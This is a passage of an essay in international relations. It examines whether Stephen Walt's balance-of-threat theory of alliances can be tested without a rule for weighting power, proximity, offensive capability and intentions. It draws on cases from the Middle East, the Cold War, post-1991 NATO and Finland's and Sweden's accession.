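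Walt also objected that Vasquez had mistaken disagreement among realists for degeneration, and he has a good point. Two doctors can disagree about the cause of a fever while both believing in germs, and their disagreement doesn't cast doubt on the germ theory of disease. Each doctor does need to say which test result would prove them wrong. Legro and Moravcsik, who were at least as critical of Walt's theory as Vasquez was, agreed that disagreement among realists is not in itself a sign of degeneration.

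His remaining objection was that Vasquez had overlooked realists' progress by not considering all the relevant literature. Vasquez had deliberately covered only research on balancing, and said that other realist research needed separate appraisals. Progress in that other research would therefore help realism's general reputation more than balance-of-threat theory.

In *Evaluating Theories*, Waltz argued that theories should be judged more by what they explain than by what they predict. Legro and Moravcsik report that he also wrote that Walt had mistaken "the imaginative application of the theory" for a new theory. On this view, Waltz's theory describes the general pressures on states, and anyone who uses it to explain a particular alliance has to add other facts, such as geography or a leader's aims. If Walt did only that, he did not change the theory, and Vasquez was wrong to accuse him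 of a degenerating change. But Walt could not accept this defence without giving up his claim that balance-of-threat theory was superior to balance-of-power theory.

Using the theory to explain rather than predict does not help much with the missing weights either. To explain an alignment by threat, an analyst has to show why hostility outweighed power, or the reverse. If the analyst decides this only after seeing which side a government joined, the same four sources could have explained the opposite choice just as well.

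The Elmans' 1997 reply defined the core of realism as rational, strategic states seeking survival under anarchy with limited resources. This gives Vasquez part of what he asked for, a statement of what realists cannot give up, but it is broad enough that many scholars who do not consider themselves realists could accept it. Schweller argued that the new research refined Waltz's claim about balancing without refuting it. He distinguished states content with the existing order from those that want to change it, and made different predictions about the alliances each would form.

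Christensen and Snyder defended their attempt to combine several theories. Legro and Moravcsik welcomed it but could not tell whether Christensen and Snyder saw the result as an improvement to realism or a mixture of realism and something else.

### Legro and Moravcsik's objections

Legro and Moravcsik agreed with much of Vasquez's analysis, but disagreed that balancing was a strong test of realism and that realism was beyond saving. They first criticize Walt over weights, then raise an objection they considered more serious.

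Some critics argued that Walt's theory is fundamentally indeterminate because he combined power and intentions into a single variable without weighting them in advance. They noted that numerous others had said so before. Their example was the Cold War, in which many countries joined the stronger, American-led side. They asked how anyone could judge, even in principle, whether this supported Walt's theory. Walt could say that Soviet intentions and proximity had outweighed American power. But if the same countries had sided with Moscow, he could have said that American power had outweighed everything else.

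In Vasquez's argument, it takes two theories, Waltz's and Walt's, to cover both choices. Here a single theory covers both.

Legro and Moravcsik's larger complaint was about what "threat" includes. They held that a school of thought is useful only if its assumptions are coherent and set it apart from its rivals. They proposed three assumptions for realism. The first is that states, or whatever political groups have taken their place, act rationally and as units under anarchy. The second is that their underlying goals conflict and do not vary from one state to another. The third is that the outcome of their bargaining depends on who controls more material resources.

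They contrasted realism with three other schools. Liberal theories, in their sense, explain what states do by what states want, which in turn depends on domestic politics and economic interests. Institutionalist theories stress international rules and organizations. Epistemic theories stress shared beliefs about how the world works and which policies will succeed. (The label "epistemic" was their own, and it puzzled some of the people they applied it to.)

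On this scheme, aggregate power, offensive capability and proximity are realist causes, but aggressive intentions are not. A government may seem aggressive because of its domestic politics, a liberal explanation, or because of what other governments believe about it, an epistemic one. Legro and Moravcsik complained that Walt never made clear which he meant. They concluded that his idea of threat excludes almost no cause of alliance except irrational, altruistic or incoherent behaviour. Nearly every theory expects rational states to ally against threats to their interests. The theories disagree about what makes a state threatening, and Walt's list includes most of their answers.

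This also makes it hard to test the theory against its rivals. Walt treated ideology as a competing explanation and argued that it mattered less than threat, but he counted an alliance as ideological only if the partners shared a formal doctrine. If governments allied against a state because they found its ideology aggressive, he counted this as a response to threat. Legro and Moravcsik pointed out that scholars argue far more often that ideology works in this second way. Walt's own explanations cite pan-Arabism, Hitler's expansionist ideas and Moscow's claim to lead the communist world as sources of threat.

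The complaints about weights and borrowing are independent. Walt could have made his theory more determinate by giving each source of threat a weight of 0.25 and a clear scale, but it would still have included intentions. Dropping intentions to satisfy Legro and Moravcsik would have made the theory purely material, but he would still have needed a rule for comparing a powerful distant state with a weaker neighbor.

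A weight would also have to be measurable. Legro and Moravcsik make this point about Joseph Grieco, a realist who studies trade negotiations. Grieco argued that states care both about their own gains from a deal and about whether a partner gains more. If a state gains V and its partner gains W, the deal is worth V − k(W − V) to the state, where k is how much the state minds the gap. If the state gains 5 and its partner gains 8, the deal is worth 2 when k is 1, so the state should accept it, but −1 when k is 2, so the state should refuse.

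Grieco's formula has an explicit weight, k. Legro and Moravcsik replied that nobody can observe k directly, and that as far as they knew nobody had tried to measure it separately from what states do. An analyst who infers a high k from a refusal and then uses it to explain the same refusal has explained nothing. The same would be true of a historian who inferred weights for threat from one alliance and used them to explain that alliance. Using those weights to predict the next alliance, however, would be a fair test.

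The complaint about borrowing matters less if the question is whether Walt's theory is true, because a good explanation of alliances is no worse for being partly liberal. The theory as a whole also makes predictions that a purely liberal or epistemic theory would not. If two governments seem equally aggressive and have equally large and well-equipped armies, but one is next door and the other is an ocean away, Walt expects the nearer one to cause more alarm. A theory based only on domestic politics or shared beliefs would give no reason to expect any difference.

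### The exchange of 2000

The following year, *International Security* printed five letters in response. *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*, by Feaver, Hellmann and colleagues, mostly objected to Legro and Moravcsik's definition of realism. William Wohlforth argued that the definition would exclude even Waltz, who allowed that states may have endlessly varied aims, said his theory did not require rationality, and counted political stability and competence among the elements of power. Schweller thought it would leave realists with nothing worthwhile to say about institutions, domestic politics or how leaders perceive power. He also asked why the label mattered if the research was good. Gunther Hellmann took a similar view and was happy for Walt to call himself a realist.

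Peter Feaver's letter offered a more original defence, arguing that realists are concerned with the consequences of behaviour as much as with its causes. A government may ignore the distribution of power because of domestic politics or ideology, but realists expect it to suffer as a result. Feaver admitted that realists had not found a good way to measure such punishment. Applying his approach to Walt's theory would also need the missing aggregation rule, because nobody can show that a government suffered for allying against the wrong state without knowing which state was the main threat.

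Legro and Moravcsik replied that they objected to realists presenting a combination of causes from different schools as a success for realism, not to the combination itself. They thought it would be clearer to report that realist factors explain some of what happened and liberal factors explain the rest. That is reasonable advice, but dividing the credit this way also requires judging how much each factor mattered. They would make that judgment after studying the evidence, and Walt could do the same, but he could not then use it to show that his theory had predicted the result.

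None of the five letters answers the objection about weights. The closest is Jeffrey Taliaferro's, in which he claims that all contemporary realists treat anarchy and the distribution of power as the primary determinants of foreign policy. "Primary" suggests a ranking with power first. Adopting it would give Walt a partial rule, but a strange one for him, since his theory began with states that seemed to care about something else more than power. Legro and Moravcsik replied that Taliaferro's standard would exclude Walt's account of the Cold War, because that account gives "preponderant causal weight" to non-realist factors. This reply is hard to reconcile with their earlier objection. If Walt supplied no weights, it is not clear how they could tell that intentions mattered most, especially as proximity and offensive capability pointed to the same outcome.

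Walt did not take part in the exchange. He had commented on the original article before publication, and Legro and Moravcsik thanked him and several others for "repeated, detailed corrections and rebuttals", but they kept the objection about weights. The five replies of 1997 answered Vasquez, who had not raised that objection. Legro and Moravcsik cited all five and still treated the matter as open.

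### What the theory still forbids

Walt's theory rules out some outcomes even without weights for the sources of threat. The weights matter only when one state ranks higher on some sources and a second state ranks higher on others. If one state ranks higher on every source, it is the greater threat however the sources are weighted, and the theory rules out a pattern in which governments usually join it against the other.

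The theory also implies that if a state becomes more aggressive while its power, position and forces stay the same, it becomes more threatening, however these factors are weighted. Other governments may be slow to react, but they should not generally move closer to it. Sweden and Finland moved in the predicted direction when they joined NATO. If Russia's neighbours had generally allied with Moscow, that would have been evidence against the theory.

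Walt also claimed that states in general balance far more often than they bandwagon. A researcher could test this without an aggregation rule by counting only the alliances in which the main threat was clear. If most governments in those cases had joined the threatening state, the theory would be wrong whatever weights were chosen.

Some of the evidence Vasquez used against Waltz may be a test of this kind. Schroeder argued that states mainly responded to Napoleon by hiding or bandwagoning. After 1793 many states left the first coalition against revolutionary France, and others joined the French side after its victories, as in late 1799 when the second coalition collapsed. Schroeder thought that states resisted, when they did, because France kept attacking them. For many of the smaller states on its borders, Napoleonic France was close to a case of dominance. It was very strong and next door,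 had the best army in Europe, and kept invading other countries. If Schroeder is right, this counts against Walt as well as Waltz, and Walt could not answer by adjusting the weights.

Walt could also point to his exception for weak and exposed states, particularly those with no useful allies. Many of the German and Italian states fit that description. Austria and Prussia fit it much less well, so their conduct is a better test of the theory. These exceptions make the theory harder to refute, but Walt stated them in advance, and a researcher can check whether a state was weak or had allies without looking at which side it joined.

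The charge of indeterminacy is too broad if it means that no evidence could count against Walt's theory. But the sources of threat conflict often enough that the theory may make clear predictions in only a minority of cases.

Even when the sources of threat conflict, the theory could rule out some combinations of choices if the rule for combining them stayed the same from case to case. Suppose there are two regions, each with two states that worry a smaller neighbour. All four states are equally close to the neighbour they worry and equally well armed for attack, so they differ only in power and intentions.

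| Region | State | Aggregate power | Aggressive intentions | Neighbour's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 0.8 | 0.3 | allies against P |
| First | Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | |
| Second | R | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| Second | S | 0.4 | 0.5 | allies against S |

Each choice makes sense by itself, since the neighbour in the first region may care mostly about power and the neighbour in the second mostly about intentions. But no single rule can explain both. The first choice requires P to be more threatening than Q, and the second requires S to be more threatening than R. On both sources, Q is ahead of S and R is ahead of P, so Q must be more threatening than S, and R more threatening than P. The rule would therefore have to rank P above Q, Q above S, S above R and R above P, which is impossible.

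This holds for sums, products and any other rule under which threat rises with each source, so the contradiction can be seen without knowing the weights. In practice the scores would be uncertain, and governments also choose allies for other reasons, so one such pair of cases would not refute the theory, but a large number would.

But this test works only if Walt commits to one rule for every case, or at least says what makes the rule change. His words "in any given case" seem to allow the two neighbours to follow different rules. If so, their choices do not contradict each other, and neither do any other choices between states that lead on different sources of threat. Walt could therefore answer much of the charge of indeterminacy by saying that the weights stay the same from case to case, even if he does not know what they are.

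## What happens when the four sources point in different directions?

Past alliances can show whether any constant set of weights on the four sources of threat would explain whom states allied with, though Walt never said that the weights stay constant. The useful cases are those in which one state was more threatening on some sources and its rival was more threatening on others. Walt's study of the Middle East contains many such cases.

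### The Middle East, 1955–1979

Walt listed the Middle Eastern alliances from the Baghdad Pact of 1955 to the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty of 1979 and judged whether the governments that joined them were siding against the main threat or with it. He also checked whether the alliances could be explained by shared ideology, foreign aid, or political penetration, which is one state's manipulation of another's domestic politics. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, noted that none of Walt's critics had surveyed the region's alliances as extensively.

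*The Origins of Alliances* (Slantchev 2001), a review named after Walt's book, summarizes the results. External threats were the most frequent cause of alliances, and balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. The two superpowers chose partners to counter each other, while regional states were indifferent to the global balance and allied against threats from other regional states. Strong offensive forces and aggressive aims made a state more likely to face an opposing alliance.

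Different sources of threat seem to have mattered to different kinds of state. Aggregate power alone can explain what the superpowers did, since each was the other's only rival of comparable strength. It cannot explain what the regional states did, because if Syria or Saudi Arabia had cared mainly about power, each would have worried about Washington or Moscow rather than Cairo or Baghdad. This is about as close as Walt came to weighting the four sources, and the rough weights differ between superpowers and other states.

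Walt derived the regional pattern from his cases, so those cases cannot test it, but others can. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, he concluded that balance-of-threat theory also best explained the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. India and Pakistan fit the regional pattern well. Pakistan accepted American help mainly because of India, and India later relied on Moscow because of Pakistan and China.

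The difficulty arises when two states in a region pose different kinds of threat. In the mid-1950s, Jordan was a weak kingdom that had to consider three stronger states.

| Source of threat | Egypt | Iraq | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Largest population, most prestige among Arabs | Fewer people, oil money, British backing | Small population, well organized |
| Proximity | No land border | Long desert border | Long armistice line, running through Jerusalem |
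| Offensive capability | Soviet-bloc arms from 1955, but a heavy defeat in Sinai in 1956 | Modest | Overran Sinai in about a week in 1956 |
| Aggressive intentions | Calls for Arab unity, hostile to conservative monarchs | Ruled by the Jordanian king's cousin | Border raids and an unsettled war |

Israel is the main threat under a rule that puts most of the weight on proximity and offensive capability, while Egypt is the main threat under one that favours population, prestige and designs on the throne. The product rule and any gate on intentions both exclude Iraq, but neither decides between Israel and Egypt.

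Jordan's conduct does not settle the question either. By 1956 Jordan had aligned with Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia. According to Slantchev's summary, this was because Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, used nationalist feeling to intimidate Jordan into accepting his leadership. That success made Nasser a greater threat to his neighbours than Iraq. In 1957, with American encouragement, Jordan and Saudi Arabia broke with him and sided with Iraq. Ten years later King Hussein of Jordan flew to Cairo and signed a defence pact with Nasser, six days before Israel attacked.

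Jordan's 1967 pact with Egypt was balancing if Israel was Jordan's main threat, and bandwagoning if Egypt was. An alliance with Saudi Arabia against Egypt could also have counted as balancing. It is hard to think of an alliance Jordan could have made that year that would have contradicted the theory. Walt's general finding has the same problem, because the share of decisions that count as balancing depends on which state the historian takes to be the main threat each time. When the sources conflict, that judgment requires the missing rule, and a historian who instead infers the main threat from the alliance will classify every alliance as balancing.

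Egypt's own history is a cleaner test. Its propaganda against other Arab governments had isolated it by 1962, when it also sent troops to Yemen, on Saudi Arabia's border. It withdrew them after Israel defeated it in 1967, and its bid to lead the Arab world ended with Nasser's death in 1970. Egypt was still as populous as before, and the Soviet Union helped it rebuild its army. The main changes were that its troops had left Yemen and its ambitions had shrunk. Egypt and Syria then formed the first effective Arab alliance against Israel, with Saudi support, and went to war in 1973. The direction of the change is enough to predict that neighbours will warm to a state that becomes less threatening. If they had grown more hostile to Egypt as it gave up its ambitions, that would have counted against Walt's theory.

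Lebovic (2004), in *Unity in Action*, argued that Walt exaggerated the quarrels among Arab states. He analyzed two databases of reported events between governments, covering 1948–78 and 1966–93, using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding relationships that vary together. He found that Israel's main adversaries agreed more often than they disagreed into the 1970s, and that their conflict with Israel was an important reason. He concluded that Arab nationalism limited what Arab leaders could do and that ideology mattered more than Walt supposed.

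Friendly events are a looser standard than alliances, since a leader risks little by denouncing a common enemy. Arab governments repeatedly failed to form a working alliance against Israel before 1973, and in the fighting of 1969–70 the others left the burden to Egypt. Lebovic's evidence is still relevant to who the main threat was. If the states bordering Israel feared it most throughout, Jordan's pacts with Nasser look like balancing against Israel, and its break with him in 1957 becomes harder to explain.

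The political scientist James Morrow called Walt's result unsurprising in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Literature Review* (2011). States threaten each other when they disagree about something one of them wants to change, while allies have to agree about some set of issues. A government will therefore seldom have enough in common with a state that threatens it to become its ally. If so, a high share of balancing is weak evidence about which source of threat mattered. Schweller objected that Walt counted only giving in to a threat as bandwagoning. Many states join the stronger side for profit, and they can do so without facing any serious threat, so a count of responses to threats will miss them.

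Recent work on the region also lacks an aggregation rule. In *Common Threats, Misaligned Perceptions and the Dilemma of Security Cooperation in the Middle East*, the Fudan University scholar Zhang Chuchu (2026) studied why shared dangers have produced so little cooperation there since the uprisings of 2011. She found that common threats had made governments warier of one another. Her revision of Walt's theory sensibly adds a variable for how each government ranks the threats it faces, since two governments can agree that Iran and the Islamic State are both dangerous and still disagree about which comes first. But an aggregation rule is supposed to produce that ranking, so predicting it still requires knowing how governments arrive at it.

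### The Cold War coalition

Critics used the Cold War coalition to show that Walt's theory could explain either choice. The American side had a large lead in output and population. According to *Testing theories of alliance formation*, the overall gap changed little between 1950 and the late 1980s, except that China's move towards the West widened it.

The other three sources pointed to the Soviet Union as the greater threat. In Walt's account, as Slantchev summarizes it, the Soviet Union's location also helps to explain its weapons. Because it might have to fight on several fronts, it planned to attack and bought weapons that frightened its neighbours further. The United States, by contrast, bordered only two countries and had tolerant relations with both.

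How much weight would power have needed to reverse the result? Suppose that a West German official had scored the two superpowers like this, with power measured relative to the leader in 1950 and the other scores invented:

| State | Aggregate power | Proximity | Offensive capability | Aggressive intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Soviet Union | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

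Averaging the four scores with equal weights gives the Soviet Union 0.71 and the United States 0.475. Multiplying the scores gives the Soviet Union 0.196 and the United States 0.012, so the Soviet Union comes first again. The maximum rule, which uses only each state's highest score, puts the United States first, by 1 to 0.9.

In a weighted sum, call the weight on power *w* and divide the rest equally among the other three sources. The American lead on power is 0.66. The Soviet leads on the others are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6. The two sides are level when

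0.66*w* = 1.6 × (1 − *w*)/3

which gives a *w* of about 0.45. Power would have to count for nearly two and a half times as much as each of the other sources before the United States became the greater threat to West Germany.

Others would choose different scores, but the Soviet Union would keep its lead under many of them. For the scores to explain a West German alliance with Moscow, Walt would have had to give power a very high weight, which would have made most other countries' alliances with Washington hard to explain. He could also have argued that West Germany was exposed, but with American troops already on its soil, it had a useful ally. The case therefore tests the theory better than the critics allowed, provided that the weights stay the same across countries.

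Latin America supports Walt's argument much less. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, closer to Mexico and Guatemala, and far better able to invade them. Only intentions could have made the Soviet Union the greater threat, but in 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government. Yet most Latin American governments were allied with the United States under the 1947 Rio Treaty. After its 1959 revolution, Cuba allied with the Soviet Union instead.

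Walt's theory can accommodate all of this. Cuba was balancing against a hostile neighbour. The others may have feared communism more than they feared Washington, or they may have bandwagoned because they were weak and had no useful ally available. Each explanation is believable, but together they cover so many possible outcomes that Latin American alliances provide almost no evidence for or against the theory, unless a historian can show what each government feared before it chose a side.

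China is an easier case to compare because it changed sides. It signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in 1950, when it saw the United States as the protector of its defeated Nationalist enemies. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and in the 1970s China moved towards the United States. The distances had not changed. Soviet forces near China had grown, and Soviet aims looked more hostile than in 1950, while the United States was withdrawing from Vietnam and seeking better relations. Both changes made the Soviet Union more threatening relative to the United States, however the four sources are weighted. If China had moved closer to Moscow in those years, Walt's theory would have had difficulty explaining it.

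In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt also called the international position of the United States extremely favourable and expected it to remain so. Many American officials at the time still worried about allies drifting towards neutrality. Within four years the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, and no NATO member had defected. Walt deserves some credit for this forecast, although someone using a theory that stressed trade or democracy could have made the same one without any of his four sources.

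### The coalition that did not form after 1991

The Soviet collapse left the United States with no equal. By the mid-2000s it accounted for close to half of the world's military spending, and it could send forces to nearly any coast. Oceans separated it from the other major powers, though its overseas bases reduced the effect of distance. It claimed none of those powers' territory. To many governments it must have looked rather like State A in the hypothetical example.

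As with State A, the maximum rule makes the United States the main threat, while the product rule or a gate on intentions does not, at least for anyone who thinks the country is harmless. Its rank as a threat also depends on which other states are nearby. Poland worried about Russia, Japan worried about North Korea and China, and the United States was useful to both because it was strong.

No military coalition formed against the United States, and a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva gave this as one of two main reasons why balance-of-power theory faced an intellectual crisis. Walt's theory can better explain the lack of a coalition because it includes factors besides power. In *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, Walt argued that the United States did not threaten the other major powers' vital interests, and he also gave an explanation based on collective goods.

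The first explanation is that states did not balance because the threat was low, but under the second, they may have failed to balance even though it was high. If a coalition had formed, Walt could have explained it by citing American power and offensive capability. So before 2003, at least, almost any outcome would have fit his theory. The case would have been a harder test if he had said beforehand how threatening a distant superpower has to be before other states overcome their reluctance to take on the burden of restraining it.

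The theory also had to explain why NATO survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. The alliance's older members then had less reason to stay allied with the United States, but none of them left, and from 1999 NATO took in former Soviet allies. The new members' fear of Russia fits the theory easily, but the loyalty of the Netherlands or Portugal fits less well, unless habit, shared institutions or caution about Russia's future kept them in.

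The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a better test. American power, location and forces changed little in the months before it, but many governments came to see American intentions as more aggressive. The direction of that change alone predicts that those governments would distance themselves somewhat from the United States. Scholars disagreed about whether they did in the "soft balancing" debate, which *International Security* published in a single issue in 2005.

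Robert Pape argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* that other states had begun soft balancing, which means using diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy to delay or frustrate a superpower's military plans without challenging its forces directly. France, Germany and Russia had opposed the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament had refused to let American troops attack Iraq from its territory. Pape blamed the Bush administration's policy of preventive war for changing how others saw American aims, and warned that continued aggressive policies could eventually lead to traditional military balancing.

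In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied that ordinary motives explained the same behaviour. Russia sold weapons to China because its arms industry needed customers. Governments opposed the Iraq war because they thought it would make their own regions less safe or because their voters opposed it. Brooks and Wohlforth did not deny that American policy had provoked resistance, but they argued that it could be explained without a theory of balancing against American power.

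In *Waiting for Balancing*, Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander looked for the usual signs of military balancing, such as large increases in defence spending and new alliances, and found none. They argued that soft balancing was indistinguishable from routine diplomatic friction. They thought most states had little cause for alarm, because American policy after 2001 targeted terrorists and a few hostile governments.

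Their point about friction is hard to answer. If a vote at the United Nations counts as balancing, states have balanced against the United States in every decade since 1945. Pape could still make a narrower case by showing that opposition rose most among governments whose opinion of American intentions had worsened most. Those governments' motives would then matter less, because Walt's theory would at least have predicted the direction of the change correctly. Britain, Spain and Poland supported the invasion of Iraq, so a fair test would have to record each government's view of American aims before recording what it did.

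The absence of military balancing is not decisive either, because Walt did not specify how threatening a state must be before others balance against it. A researcher can always say that Iraq made the United States look more threatening, but not by enough to produce a coalition.

Governments may also wait because they expect to learn more. Savic and Shirkey's *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), a book about responses to potential threats such as China's rise, emphasizes a rising state's actions, the balance of forces and the value of delay. A government that is unsure what a powerful state wants can put off a costly alliance until the evidence improves, so long as waiting does not leave it too weak to resist. An analyst who sees no response may conclude that the government gives little weight to power, when it is still undecided about the powerful state's intentions.

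### Finland and Sweden join NATO

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO that May. Finland became a member in April 2023, and Sweden followed in March 2024 after Turkey and Hungary delayed its accession. Sweden had avoided military alliances for about two centuries, and Finland had stayed outside them since the Second World War.

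A comparison of the threat from Russia before and after the invasion can ignore the sources that stayed the same. Finland's 1,340-kilometre border with Russia had not moved, and Russia's population and economy had not suddenly grown. Russia's perceived aggressiveness had risen sharply, and its offensive capability may have changed. If its capability had stayed constant or risen, Russia would have become more threatening under any rule in which threat rises with each source.

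In the spring of 2022, Finnish officials grew more worried about Russia's forces because Russia could gather more than 100,000 troops against one country without a general mobilization and was ready to take bigger risks. But by the time Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, the Russian army had failed to take Kyiv and had lost many men and vehicles. Russia had also sent units from bases near Finland to fight in Ukraine. At least in the short run, it was less able to invade Finland than it had been in January.

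The case may therefore need weights after all, though not very precise ones. Suppose a Finnish planner raised Russia's score for intentions from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowered its score for offensive capability from 0.7. In an equally weighted sum, the total rises as long as capability stays above 0.4. Under the product rule, capability must stay above 0.4375, because 0.8 × 0.4375 equals 0.5 × 0.7. The two rules disagree only if the new capability score falls in the small gap between these numbers. If the sum counted capability twice as much as intentions, however, a drop to 0.55 would be enough to cancel the higher score for intentions.

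Few planners would have rated Russia that low for long. It still had a large army and nuclear weapons, and it could replace much of what it had lost. In December 2022 its defence minister announced plans for a new army corps in Karelia, next to Finland. A government deciding on an alliance it hopes will last for decades has good reason to consider the army Russia might have in ten years, not just the one then stuck in Ukraine.

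If Finland and Sweden had responded by loosening their ties with NATO and seeking Moscow's friendship, the theory would clearly have failed. Continued neutrality would have been harder to interpret. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, both countries increased their cooperation with NATO but did not apply to join. That was a smaller step in the predicted direction, after a smaller shock. The theory did not predict that the shock of 2014 would be too small to prompt an application and that the shock of 2022 would be large enough.

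Other neutral countries provide some support for the role of proximity. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland faced the same Russian army and the same apparent aims from farther away, and none of them applied to join NATO. Moldova is harder to explain by proximity. It borders Ukraine and has had Russian troops on its territory since the Soviet collapse, yet it kept its constitutional neutrality and sought membership of the European Union instead. Walt's exception for weak and exposed states covers this case, especially since NATO was unlikely to admit Moldova.

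That exception matters for Finland too. In 1948 the Soviet Union was stronger than Russia was in 2022, just as close, and victorious in a recent war against Finland. On those sources it was the greater threat, and few Finns would have thought Stalin's aims less aggressive than Putin's. Yet Finland signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union and joined NATO only when it faced a weaker Russia. The obvious difference is that in 2022 Finland had a strong army of its own and a large alliance willing to admit it. Walt had said in advance that the availability of allies affects whether states balance, but it is not one of his four sources of threat. Even a perfect rule for combining the four would therefore have ranked the Soviet Union of 1948 as the greater threat, but would not have predicted that Finland would accommodate the Soviet Union and ally against Russia.

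## Have later researchers supplied the missing rule?

A historian can describe a threat in words, but comparing hundreds of alliances statistically requires a number, and so a rule for calculating it. The political scientists Leeds and Savun needed such a rule for *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), a study of why governments end alliances early, which they revised and published the following year. If states ally because they feel threatened, as Walt held, an alliance should be more likely to break down once the threat fades. To test this, Leeds and Savun needed a level of threat for each member of each alliance in every year.

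### Threat as a formula

Some earlier researchers counted a state as threatening if it had been in military disputes with the country concerned. Leeds and Savun objected that alliances deter disputes, so a few years without disputes may only mean that the alliance is working. They could have identified threats from the enemies named in alliance treaties, but only 90 of the 304 treaties in their sample named any.

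Instead they relied on two findings from research on war. Most conflicts involve neighbours or major powers, and states with similar foreign policies are less likely to fight. So for each country and year they listed its neighbours and the global powers, crossed off its allies and the states whose foreign policies resembled its own, and added up the capabilities of the rest. As a formula:

threat to *i* = Σ power(*j*) × reach(*i*, *j*) × unallied(*i*, *j*) × dissimilar(*i*, *j*)

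The sum runs over every other state *j*. Reach is 1 if *j* is a global power or a neighbour of *i*, and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are also 1 or 0.

Under this gate rule, a state that fails any one of the three conditions adds nothing, however strong it is, and a state that passes all three adds its full power. Among states that pass, differences in distance and hostility don't matter, so a cool neighbour counts as much as an equally strong one that is massing troops on the border. The rule has no separate term for offensive capability.

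The gates also contain a weighted sum. Leeds and Savun measured power with the Composite Indicator of National Capabilities (CINC), which averages a state's share of the world total on six measures: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. With equal weights on these six, the CINC put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the 1980s, while Walt's figures for economic output put the American side far ahead. A researcher who used the CINC for that decade would see nothing puzzling in Western Europe's alliance with the United States.

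The formula gives a definite answer for the three invented states: A, the distant great power with no apparent hostility; B, the middling state; and C, the weak but very hostile neighbour. Assuming that B and C both border the small country, that A counts as a global power, and that the small country has no alliance with any of them, the answer depends on A's foreign policy. If it resembles the small country's, the formula excludes A and ranks B above C because B is stronger. If it differs, A ranks first. Because the formula ranks the states that pass its gates by power alone, C can be the main threat only if the gates exclude both A and B.

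### Measuring intentions by alliances

The condition about foreign policy stands in for intentions. Leeds and Savun used a measure called the S score, which compares two states' alliances with every country in the world. In its simplest version,

S = 1 − 2*d*

where *d* is the average difference between the two states' alliance commitments, as a share of the largest possible difference. Two states with identical alliances score 1, and two with completely opposite ones score −1. Leeds and Savun treated a pair as dissimilar if it scored below 0.775, the median for pairs of neighbours and pairs that included a global power between 1816 and 2000. By construction, about half of those pairs fell below the line. The line marks the middle of the data, and nothing about it shows that governments start to worry there.

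Two states also need many unshared allies to score below 0.775, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.1125. If two neighbours in a world of 150 states each have defence pacts with five countries and share none of them, they differ on 10 countries out of 150, so *d* is about 0.067 and S is about 0.87. They count as friendly even if they loathe each other. India and Pakistan had few formal allies in the 1980s, so they would probably have counted as friendly too.

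The political scientist Steven Miller made a more general complaint on his website, in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026). He thinks researchers use alliances to measure similar foreign policies "because we have data on them", although states sign alliances for any number of reasons. Weighting the scores by each country's power, in his view, only adds a second anachronism for recent years. (Leeds and Savun used the unweighted version.)

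A further difficulty for Walt's theory is that changing sides can itself lower a government's threat score. If a government leaves one bloc and joins the other, its new treaties remove its former enemies from its list of threats, so its score falls. A statistical analysis would then associate this fall with the end of its old alliance, even though both followed from the decision to change sides. Leeds and Savun partly controlled for this by including a separate variable for years in which a member formed a new outside alliance, but a new ally stays off the list of threats long after that year.

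### What the formula found

Leeds and Savun studied 304 two-state alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 180 ended early because a member broke the terms or the members renegotiated their main obligations. For each year of an alliance, Leeds and Savun compared the threat to each member with its level when the alliance began. They recorded a decline if the threat to either member had dropped by more than 30%.

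After such a decline, the risk that the alliance would end early was 62% higher. If 5% of alliances would otherwise have ended early in a given year, about 8% would end early at this higher risk. A change of more than 10% in a member's own power raised the risk by 88%, and a change in a member's political institutions raised it by 53%.

The result for threat is fragile. Leeds and Savun tried cut-offs between 10% and 50%. A fall in threat was associated with a higher risk at every cut-off, but the relationship was statistically significant only at 30%. They called their measure "quite approximate and probably very noisy" and took the result as some support for their hypothesis, which seems about right.

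The gates may account for some of the noise. Suppose a country faces a global power with 12% of the world's capabilities and an unfriendly neighbour with 4%, for a total threat of 0.16. If the global power's S score rises from 0.77 to 0.78, its entire 12% drops out of the total, and the threat falls by three-quarters. If the global power loses a quarter of its strength, the total falls to 0.13, a drop of less than 19%, and Leeds and Savun would record no decline. Most governments would surely notice the loss of strength more than the change in S score.

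Even a stronger result would not have shown that this was the right rule. That would require running the same analysis with a weighted sum, a product and several sets of gates, then seeing which rule predicted best in cases not used to choose it. Leeds and Savun did not need to do this because they wanted to explain why alliances end. They also measured the total threat to a country, while Walt's theory is about which state the country allies against. But they applied one published formula to every case, and the results could have contradicted their argument. Walt's method did not ensure that this could happen when the sources of threat conflicted.

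*Threats at Home and Abroad* (2021) reports that earlier studies had similar difficulty finding a consistent relationship between external threat and new alliances. Its explanation is that many threats come from inside a country. In data for 1946 to 2009, threats from other states encouraged defence pacts, while internal threats that made civil war more likely encouraged pacts that only oblige the members to consult. Internal threats that could easily spread across borders also encouraged promises of neutrality or non-aggression.

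If so, a single overall threat level would hide an important difference, because a government facing a hostile army and one facing rebels with foreign backers would want different treaties. The finding also adds a source of threat missing from Walt's list of four.

### Measuring the output directly

Leeds and Savun calculated total threat from its causes. In *The Geopolitical Threat Index*, Trubowitz and Watanabe (2021) instead used machine learning to identify foreign threats to the United States from text. They then compared their index with older indicators based on material capability and states' behaviour.

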